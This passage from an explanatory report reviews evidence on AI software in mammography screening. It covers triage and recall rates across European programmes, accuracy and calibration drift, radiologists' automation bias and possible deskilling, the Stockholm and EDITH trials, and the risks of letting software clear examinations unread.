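Detection rose in every row, but false positives fell clearly only in Denmark. Denmark and Sweden both used Transpara, so the software can't fully explain the difference.

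One difference between the Danish and German programmes is how they handle women with low AI scores. Denmark used one reader instead of two for these women, about two thirds of those screened, which removed one chance of a false alarm. It recalled only 0.40% of them, or 215 women, of whom 14 had cancer. In Germany, where two radiologists still read every mammogram, 1.2% of women with a "normal" tag were recalled, and about one in 95 of those recalled had cancer.

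The cut-off for low risk also matters. When Denmark raised the upper limit of its low-risk group from a score of 5 to 7 in May 2022, the recall rate fell from 2.72% to 2.29%. In the 2026 Spanish study, nobody could recall a low-risk woman, yet recalls still rose, so radiologists must have recalled many more of the remaining third of women. They read those women's examinations knowing that the software had not cleared them.

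MASAI shows a third pattern. It also had one reader for most women, but Swedish radiologists already recalled few women, so the recall rate had little room to fall, whereas the Danish programme started from an unusually high rate. Andreas Lauritzen told RSNA News, in *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, that results depend on the reading protocol, the radiologists and how they interact with the software. A programme trying to predict its own false positives would learn more from its current recall rate and planned reading rule than from the average of these studies.

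### How well accuracy carries over

The systematic review of September 2026 pooled 14 studies of software working alone, covering about 1.2 million examinations and 9,392 cancers. The software's accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.92. The AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen examination with cancer higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

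That interval describes the average accuracy across many settings. A programme about to buy software needs the prediction interval, the range in which the accuracy of a new study would probably fall, which ran from 0.73 to 0.96. At the top of that range the software would outperform most radiologists, and at the bottom it would be clearly worse than an average one. When researchers compared the software and radiologists on the same women, the radiologists did better in an Australian cohort, scoring 0.93 to the software's 0.83, but the software did better in a Korean cohort, scoring 0.80 to the radiologists' 0.74.

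The reviewers could not explain most of the spread. Newer studies were no more accurate than older ones. Results from four European cohorts were all close to 0.93, while six studies from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.84. However, three of the four European studies tested software that its makers had developed on European images. Organisers of a programme in a new region can't tell from these figures whether its accuracy would depend on the region, the product or the reading system.

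The reviewers also estimated a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4% from nine studies. Among the 10,000 women in the earlier example, software with these figures would find 51 of the 70 cancers and raise about 755 false alarms, while two radiologists found 52 cancers and raised 150 false alarms. The software ranks women well, but at the cut-offs used in these studies, people would have to dismiss most of its alarms.

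The reviewers distrust the non-randomised studies of screening programmes because these show larger gains than the randomised evidence, as confounding would produce. The pooled gain in detection was 22% in the non-randomised studies and 13% in the trials with a stronger design. Their suspicion of PRAIM's design is fair, but this difference supports it only weakly. The 13% combines MASAI with two studies that were not randomised, and MASAI alone found a gain of 29%, more than the non-randomised average. The reviewers also write that results on interval cancers are still awaited, but their search ended in December 2025 and the Swedish results came out in January 2026.

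### Dense breasts and ethnic groups

Dense tissue makes mammograms harder to read for both people and software. In PRAIM, the gain from AI was about the same in dense breasts (18.7%, confidence interval −0.5% to +41.4%) as in others (16.6%), and MASAI's results suggested the same. Other evidence shows that the software does worse on dense tissue. A Canadian evaluation in the review found that accuracy fell as density rose. Martiniussen and colleagues found that 11% of women with a high score and no cancer had extremely dense breasts, compared with only 3% of those with a high score and cancer. These findings are compatible, because software that is less accurate in dense breasts can still help radiologists, who are also less accurate there.

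There is much less evidence on ethnicity. Only one study in the review broke its results down by ethnic group, and it found the same disparities with AI as with two human readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports no systematic demographic disparities in a test of Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. This is the best evidence so far, but even a study this large gives imprecise results for small groups. A group that made up 3% of the women would number about 3,500, with perhaps 60 cancers over the study's 39 months of follow-up, so the sensitivity measured for that group could be wrong by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

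### Cancers the software misses

Researchers have tested software on old mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer, and the results look promising. Software flagged 41% of these cancers in one British study and about 45% in Norway, but at cut-offs that would not suit a recall decision. Google's software detected 25% of them in the British data. In the Dutch programme, the later cancers that only the software had detected were more often invasive, and larger by the time they were diagnosed, so they are worth finding early.

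An AI flag can prevent an interval cancer only if the software marks the right place, a radiologist believes the mark, and further tests find the tumour. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examined the first two of these steps in 46 Norwegian interval cancers.

- The software gave 27 of the 46 examinations a score of 8 or more.
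- It marked the correct place in 16 of them and the wrong place in the other 11.
- In 10 of the 16, radiologists who knew where the tumour was could see at least subtle signs of it on the screening images.

So AI might have helped find about 22% of these cancers earlier. If radiologists accepted about half of the warnings, as they did in PRAIM, that figure would fall to 11%, close to the uncertain 12% reduction in MASAI. The comparison is rough, because radiologists may accept warnings about real cancers more often than others. A Swedish study of 429 interval cancers estimated a reduction of 19% if the programme recalled 10% of women, and 11% if it recalled 4%.

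Software does little to detect tumours that leave no visible sign. Subelack and colleagues tested iCAD's software on 119 Swiss interval cancers. It gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51% of the cancers that radiologists could see in hindsight, but to only 13.4% of those they couldn't. The researchers suggest that the software can find some cancers that radiologists can't see at all, but 13.4% of women without cancer in the manufacturer's reference group also scored 50 or more.

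Some cancers also receive low scores. In Norway, 19 of the 46 interval cancers had scores of 1 to 7, which most triage rules assign to a single reader, and one of them was an obvious tumour that both radiologists had missed. Danish radiologists found 14 cancers in the low-risk group, all of them new or changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the software did not use.

### Scanners, updates and local checks

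A mammogram looks slightly different depending on the machine that took it and the program that processed it. People adjust to this easily, but software may not. Subelack and colleagues could use only 119 of their 242 examinations because the software couldn't read images from some of the older machines. Other studies in the review found that the same score corresponded to different levels of risk depending on the manufacturer.

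In a regional programme in the United Kingdom, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the cut-off the vendor had set in advance. After the programme recalibrated the cut-off on local images, the figure fell to 13.0%. The manufacturer of the X-ray machines then upgraded the machines' software, and the recall rate roughly tripled, although neither the AI nor the screening population had changed. The programme therefore needed a separate cut-off for each version of the machines' software.

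A programme that buys AI software based on a published trial will usually be running a different version within a few years. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times, and three of those updates replaced the underlying models. Denmark has moved from Transpara 1.7.0 to version 2.1.

Local checks of a product start before its first use. In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set the cut-off on 10,000 earlier examinations from each screening centre, as it planned to do before any deployment. That is enough to predict the recall rate to within about half a percentage point, but too few to check for missed cancers. Radiologists find only about 60 cancers in 10,000 screening examinations, and an estimate of sensitivity from 60 cancers has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. To measure what the software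 misses, a programme needs several times as many examinations, linked to a cancer registry.

The next step is to run the software on current examinations without showing anyone the results. Google's researchers did this at 12 British sites with 9,266 examinations. The scores had shifted from those for the stored images, and the team concluded that the cut-off needed resetting. Because the software was not advising radiologists, the error did not affect patients.

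After that, the reviewers recommend treating the software as programmes already treat human readers and X-ray machines, with four standing arrangements:

- a fixed set of the programme's own examinations, with known outcomes, on which to score every new version before it goes live;
- continuous monitoring of the distribution of scores;
- agreed limits for recall, detection and arbitration rates, with a planned response if the programme crosses one;
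- a rule that any change to the AI or to the X-ray machines triggers a new check.

Changes in the software's scores show up much sooner than changes in cancer detection. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a week and the software normally rates 7% of them as high-risk. If a machine upgrade raises that share to 10%, the weekly count rises from about 70 to about 100. Staff would notice within a week or two, because the count usually varies by only about 16 either way. If detection fell from 6 to 5 cancers per 1,000, the programme would need to screen roughly 45,000 women, almost a year's worth, to be reasonably sure of noticing. A rise in interval cancers would take even longer to notice, because the women could develop symptoms at any time in the two years after screening.

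In PRAIM, the software's manufacturer, Vara, monitored its predictions during the study. This is a normal duty of a medical device manufacturer, but a programme that relies on it alone depends on the company to report problems with its own product. In comments published by ecancer, Lång calls for continuous monitoring of AI's effects on each regional and national programme, and how they change over time. The reviewers found no published monitoring data from programmes. They want programmes to publish these data, including any limits they cross, so that others can learn from them.

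## What radiologists do when AI advises them

Von der Leyen's policy relies on doctors to notice and correct the software's mistakes, and the AI Act requires human overseers to be able to recognise the risk of automation bias. Radiologists using AI found more cancers in MASAI and PRAIM, but the software was right about most examinations, so the totals are weak evidence of how radiologists handled its mistakes. Experiments can measure this because researchers choose which advice will be wrong.

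### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential experiment, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category from BI-RADS, a standard scale whose main categories run from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very likely cancer). The radiologists believed that a new AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

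| Experience | Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was correct | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

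The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers probably overstates the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how often these radiologists would have chosen correctly on their own. Correct suggestions may have raised their scores on the other mammograms. A wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the woman, since categories 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy. Sánchez adds that software in clinical use makes far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that these readings had no consequences for patients.

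Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software made by Lunit. The set included 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of these (about 10) without the software, but only 39% (5 or 6) with it. The test was small, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

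The loss in a real programme would be much smaller, because the software rates most detectable cancers highly. In the example of 10,000 women, two radiologists find 52 cancers. Transpara gave its top score to 87% to 90% of such cancers in the studies that Lång and colleagues cite, which leaves five to seven with a lower score. If readers' detection of those cancers fell as much as the British readers' did, they would miss two or three more. Radiologists in the AI arm of MASAI found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than those in the control arm, and that figure already includes any such losses, because the radiologists saw the scores.

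Taib and colleagues also included 14 healthy examinations that the software had marked as suspicious. The readers' specificity on these rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The low scores beside the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks that scored between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers chose recall without AI, but only two did with it. The readers were also seeing the images for the second time, which could have helped.

 

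Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI, which raised false alarms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated the false-alarm scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. Each group made only 30 such readings, so this hardly outweighs the mammography results, but it suggests that experts resist false alarms better than false reassurance.

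### Why readers follow, ignore or overlook

Automation bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. Ordinary double reading has the same weakness when the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, as in the control arm of MASAI.

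AI advice can also change how sure a reader feels. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons residents (doctors training as specialists) gave for revising their judgements after seeing AI output. Those who changed the BI-RADS category sometimes did so because the software had pointed out something they had missed. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

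A missing AI mark can mislead radiologists as much as a wrong one. When Taib and colleagues' readers looked at cancers that the software had not marked, they fixed their eyes on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to this narrower search. The change seems too small to explain them, since the readers' eyes paused only 6% less often, while the share of these cancers that they found fell by about 45%. Some readers probably saw the tumour and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

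The opposite error is to dismiss a correct warning, which radiologists call algorithmic aversion. It is harder to study in live screening, where MASAI's radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest scores and PRAIM's rejected more than 1,000 warnings, because many of those decisions were right. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in Strasbourg with 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI system.

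Second readers were more suspicious of the AI than of a human first reader, and about twice as likely to correct its mistakes, mostly by removing false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. This cancelled much of the benefit of a second look, which found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed over the whole experiment. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did.

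People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Triage makes cancers rarer still for the single reader. In MASAI's first analysis, radiologists found cancer in about one in 200 women in the control arm, but in only about one in 5,000 of the women in the AI arm whom the AI scored 1 to 7. At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist reading only that low-scoring group would find about one cancer every 100 hours.

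Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the rarity of cancer in screening, because they need many cancers in a small set of images. The radiologists who read first in Strasbourg correctly cleared 84.5% of healthy breasts, whereas specificity in the MASAI screening trial was 98.5%. Readers who expect many cancers flag more images as suspicious, so error rates from experiments don't apply directly to screening.

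The low score itself may add to the problem. In an eye-tracking study with 12 radiologists and 150 women, Jessie Gommers and colleagues found that readers were more accurate with AI support. Gommers told RSNA that a low score probably reassured them and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the readers spent more time on areas the software flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Programmes hope for faster reading of low-risk images, but it also makes a cancer outside the flagged areas easier to miss.

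Anchoring means holding on to the first piece of information one receives. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist who notices fine lines radiating from a lump but sets the concern aside after seeing the software's low score. The obvious protection is to have the radiologist judge the image before seeing the score.

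AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports a study by Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, which tested how radiologists respond to wrong AI suggestions. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one BI-RADS category. When the radiologists saw the altered suggestion first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they judged first, they abandoned a correct judgement for the wrong suggestion almost as often, in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

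### Does AI erode skill?

Most of the evidence on lasting loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (endoscopist) uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 but switched it on only on certain days, so they could compare examinations without AI from before and after its introduction.

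The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, so the endoscopists seem to have found fewer of the less dangerous ones.

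Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI, so something else may explain the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone caused it. Endoscopists may have looked less carefully because they were busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382, with and without AI, in the three months after.

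A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
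|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. The inexperienced endoscopists did better with AI but had not clearly learned from it. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. They did no better with the software, so they may never have come to rely on it.

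Two other results suggest that clinicians may learn from working with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six Polish endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

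Critics also dispute what the Polish decline would mean if it were real. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term skill reallocation. They argue that doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other tasks, which does harm only if they can no longer cope when the tool is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

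The idea of reallocation doesn't fit triage well. The single reader of a low-risk mammogram is there to find any cancer that the software scored too low, so unaided detection is the one skill that a programme shouldn't reallocate.

### From colonoscopy to mammography

Colonoscopy and mammography both involve looking for something uncommon while software marks suspicious places, so radiologists could plausibly lose vigilance in a similar way. But an endoscopist also has to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall, and can't find what never appears on the screen. A radiologist works with still images, can return to them, and often has a colleague's reading or a consensus meeting as a check. So even if the Polish effect is real, its size doesn't transfer to mammography.

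MASAI offers some indirect evidence on whether working with AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. The same sixteen radiologists read for both arms over about 20 months, so a loss of skill should have lowered detection in the control arm. Detection there averaged 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, the same as the programme normally found before the trial. Among the last 12,800 women it was 4.6, a dip that chance could easily explain. Budzyń and colleagues point out in their reply that a loss of skill in the control group of a colonoscopy trial would make AI look better than it is, and the same would apply to MASAI. Its figures show little sign of this, but the radiologists were experienced and still read about half of their sessions without AI.

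People who learn to read mammograms after a programme adopts triage may never learn to read them well without AI. Pesapane's column mentions a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. But the study measured their performance with AI, so it doesn't show whether they became better at reading without it.

Double reading also trains new readers. When they miss a cancer that the other reader sees, they learn what to look for at the consensus meeting. If only a tenth of women get two readers, new readers lose that feedback on the other examinations. MASAI avoided the problem by letting only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone. A programme could limit trainees to second readings of high-risk examinations, but one in 14 of those women has cancer, so trainees would see many tumours and too little of the normal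 variation among healthy breasts.

Trainees could read low-risk examinations as additional readers, but this would use some of the time that AI saves. Reading archived mammograms with known outcomes would give them faster feedback, including on cancers that both radiologists and software had missed.

Triage also leaves fewer readings to share among readers. With double reading, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year needs 200,000 readings, enough for 57 readers to do the 3,500 a year that the European guidelines suggest as a minimum. With 45% fewer readings, only 31 could reach that minimum. This isn't a problem for a programme that can't fill its posts, but it leaves fewer experienced readers available if the software fails or the programme withdraws it.

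### Which remedies have researchers measured?

| Remedy | Evidence with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Milan: readers followed wrong advice in 34% of cases instead of 36% |
| Heatmaps that show which areas influenced the AI | Milan: readers followed wrong advice in about 18% of cases instead of 36% |
| Telling second readers who read first | Strasbourg: they corrected 19.1% of errors instead of 13.6% |
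| Teaching doctors about AI | A trial of 44 trained physicians, with no untrained group for comparison |
| Hiding low scores | Indirect only |
| Inserting known test cases | Indirect only |
| Feedback on missed cancers | Indirect only |
| Minimum reading volumes | Indirect only |

Heatmaps had the largest measured effect, and inexperienced readers benefited most. But the radiologists in Milan used heatmaps only on their third reading of the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Sánchez warns that such explanations are approximations added after the software has reached its result, and that a persuasive one can increase trust without helping doctors recognise errors. Heatmaps also offer little protection when the software overlooks a tumour, because they are unlikely to highlight it.

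It is still worth having radiologists judge before they see the AI's advice, despite the weak result from Milan. If they log that first verdict, a programme can count how often they change their minds and check whether they were right to. The Milan researchers recommend keeping such a record. A stricter rule would let a first verdict of "recall" stand unless a colleague agreed to drop it, which would require some extra consensus work.

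Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

Hiding low scores would only partly remove the reassurance that Gommers suspects they give readers. Readers who know that the software marks every suspicious examination would learn the same thing from an empty screen as from a low score. To hide low scores properly, a programme would have to withhold the AI's output for some examinations at random, including suspicious ones. MASAI hid the marks on examinations scoring below 8 but displayed the score, so it did not test the effect of hiding low scores.

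Inserting known cancers into the worklist adds little reading. Airports use a similar method, projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of bags to keep screeners alert. Among 5,000 low-risk examinations containing one detectable cancer, ten inserted cases would raise the frequency to about one in 450 and add 0.2% to the reading. If the method works as hoped, this would be enough to keep readers alert, but measuring a reader's skill would take much longer. Even with 50 test cancers, the estimate of a reader's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and at this rate a reader would have to read 25,000 examinations to see that many.

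Feedback from real misses is even slower. At the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control arm, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read those of about nine women who go on to have an interval cancer. In the Swiss review by Subelack and colleagues, radiologists could see signs of cancer on 31% of the mammograms taken before an interval cancer was diagnosed. The radiologist would therefore have about three useful cases a year to learn from, some of them two years late, so teams would learn more by reviewing their cases together.

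Minimum reading volumes ensure that radiologists get practice, but practice alone doesn't prevent automation bias. In Milan, the most experienced readers followed wrong advice in 30% of cases when they saw it first, compared with 42% among the least experienced. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' experience. A minimum volume also ensures less practice if most of the readings are quick confirmations of a low AI score.

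van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. If a programme with the 45% saving from triage returned one woman in ten, chosen at random, to double reading without AI, its saving would fall to about 40%. In exchange, its radiologists would keep practising unaided, and it would have a continuous comparison from which to learn whether their detection was declining.

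## Replacing one reader, both readers or the profession

Von der Leyen's promise that AI will not replace doctors could rule out any of three changes: dropping one of the two human readings of each mammogram, letting software clear some examinations without a human looking at them (standalone reading), or employing fewer radiologists. People on both sides of the debate conflate these changes, but a country could accept single reading with AI and still refuse standalone reading.

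Some programmes, including Copenhagen's, have already dropped the second reading for most women. This kind of triage is compatible with the promise only if the promise means that a doctor looks at every woman's mammogram. If it means that software never does work that a doctor used to do, Copenhagen broke it in 2021.

### One radiologist plus AI in Stockholm

Triage keeps two human readers for the examinations most likely to show cancer. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested a bigger change, making AI one of the two readers for every woman. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's results for 55,581 women screened between April 2021 and June 2022.

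Two radiologists and software from the South Korean company Lunit independently read each woman's mammograms. If any of the three flagged the examination, two radiologists discussed it, this time with access to the software's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out afterwards what would have happened with only some of the readers.

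| Who reads first | Human readings per woman | Sent to discussion | Recalled | False positives | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 2 | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1 | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 0 | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 2 | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists, a gain of 4% (confidence interval 0% to 9%), and raised 84 fewer false alarms. The researchers had aimed only to rule out a loss of more than 15%, roughly the gap in sensitivity between the best and the worst quarter of Swedish radiologists. This arrangement also led to 21% more discussions, although the review by Sossavi and colleagues lists the increase as a fall. Per 100,000 women, the hospital would save 100,000 readings and hold 1,562 more discussions.

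The AI flagged 1,898 examinations that both radiologists had passed. Discussion of these led to 87 recalls, and 19 of the women recalled had cancer, more than one in five. Radiologists flagged 2,840 examinations that the AI had passed. Of the 855 women recalled from that group, 23 had cancer, or one in 37.

The radiologists were nevertheless less likely to recall women whom only the AI had flagged (4.6%) than women whom only a radiologist had flagged (14.2%), according to DOTmed. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. If so, the trial understates what the software could find.

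No group of women in the trial went without the second radiologist, so it can't show whether dropping that reading would increase or reduce interval cancers. The 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, all the images came from one make of machine, and the trial excluded women with breast implants. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, and Fredrik Strand, the principal investigator, has received speaker fees from the company.

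The hospital adopted the method in June 2023, and its radiologists now spend the time saved on breast cancer patients, according to Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023). Dutch researchers have since reported a similar result. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes their finding that one human reader and AI detected more cancers than two readers at every level of breast density. The people who read mammograms also seem to like this arrangement best, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study.

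### EDITH, the British trial

The United Kingdom is now testing AI as second reader and AI triage side by side. The EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms and a target of 660,000 women, six times as many as in MASAI, in about 30 centres.

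- Control: two human experts read each examination.
- AI as second reader: one expert reads the examination, and the software then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- Triage: the software scores the examination first. One expert reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they know the score. A very high score sends the examination to arbitration whatever the readers think.

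Each centre runs all three arms and switches between them by clinic day, so all women screened there on the same day have the same kind of reading. The researchers randomly assign one AI product to each centre. A difference between products could therefore be due to a difference between centres, so towards the end the team will run all the products on the same stored images. If the software can't read an examination, for instance because of implants, two experts read it, but the woman still counts in her assigned arm. The results will therefore include the software's failures, as they would in a real programme.

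The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This can only be true of decisions to recall, but clearing a woman is also a decision about cancer, and no second person looks at a low-scoring mammogram if the one expert who reads it sees nothing. The sheet does state plainly that one expert may read the images with AI, and women can opt out by telling the screening centre.

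EDITH's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. Its researchers consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a worthwhile gain, a figure taken from MASAI's first results, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. The trial is large enough to detect that gain. If British screening finds about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, chance would shift the difference between two arms of 220,000 women by only about 0.5 per 1,000 either way.

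This test does not match the decision that should follow from it. The National Health Service (NHS) will change practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present method, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. An AI arm that found exactly as many cancers as double reading, with half the readings, would meet that condition but miss the trial's target of one more cancer per 1,000. The researchers and the NHS will need to agree, preferably before they see the results, on how to treat such an outcome.

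EDITH is already behind schedule. The government announced it in February 2025, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the start date. The registry later planned to enrol the first woman in May 2026 and the last in November 2028. With recruitment starting in November 2026 and lasting three years, the first results on detection and recall would come in about 2030. Results on interval cancers will take longer, probably until around 2033, because the UK invites women only every three years and the researchers want more than three years of follow-up. Those results should be more informative than MASAI's. If about 3 women per 1,000 have an interval cancer during follow-up, each arm will have around 660 of them, compared with 82 and 93 in MASAI.

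### Examinations that nobody reads

None of EDITH's arms lets software clear a woman on its own, and neither do the programmes in Copenhagen, Stockholm or Germany. The 2026 Spanish study came closest in live screening. Cancer detection rose even though nobody read the low-risk examinations, but recalls also rose. Most of the other evidence comes from counting the cancers radiologists found among examinations that the software would have cleared.

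The largest such study is *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, which used Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021. If the programme had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that its radiologists found. The next table compares this result with three studies of live screening.

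| Study | Examinations the software scored as low-risk | Cancers radiologists found among them | Cancers per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, stored images | 712,000 (70%) | 107 | 0.15 |
| Germany (PRAIM) | 262,055 (57%) | 45 | 0.17 |
| Sweden (MASAI, first analysis) | 30,464 (76%) | 6 | 0.20 |
| Stockholm (ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone) | 52,419 (94%) | 23 | 0.44 |

The Swedish and German figures may be a little low, because some of the radiologists knew the software had scored the examination as low-risk. The Stockholm figure is higher because the software there had to clear every woman it didn't flag, including those with middling scores.

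In the example of 10,000 women, clearing 6,000 at the Norwegian or German rate would miss about one of the 52 cancers that two radiologists find, and save 12,000 of the 20,000 readings. Dropping the second reader for everyone, without using software, would miss about four, based on a meta-analysis cited by Lång (2023) in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000. Given the gain in detection in MASAI, a programme could miss one cancer among the unread examinations and still find considerably more overall than two radiologists do, if it spent some of the saved time on the remaining examinations.

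Reading these examinations also takes many hours and causes many false alarms for each cancer found. In PRAIM, the 45 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues report in examinations tagged normal came with 3,022 false alarms, or 67 for each cancer. At 39 seconds a reading, two radiologists spent a combined 126 hours for each cancer found. By the Norwegian estimate, 67 false alarms together take away around two and a half years of healthy life. Finding a cancer early may well be worth more than that, but on these figures the case for reading every low-risk mammogram is less clear-cut than it looks.

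The Norwegian study also counted 625 interval cancers among the examinations the software would have cleared, about 0.9 per 1,000. Two radiologists had missed these cancers too, so leaving the images unread would not have added them. Including the 107, about 1 in 1,000 women cleared by software alone would have had a cancer that the programme missed. Across the whole Norwegian programme, about 1.8 per 1,000 women cleared by two radiologists went on to have an interval cancer. A low software score is thus more reassuring than a clear result from two radiologists who don't know the score.

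That is a strong argument, but not all the missed cancers were subtle. In 12 of the 107, both radiologists had rated the mammogram as more suspicious than "probably benign", so a programme would have to explain to a few women why it had missed a tumour that almost any doctor would have seen. The 70% cut-off also comes from the scores of the same women it was tested on. A new programme would have to set its own cut-off in advance and risk the drift that British sites experienced.

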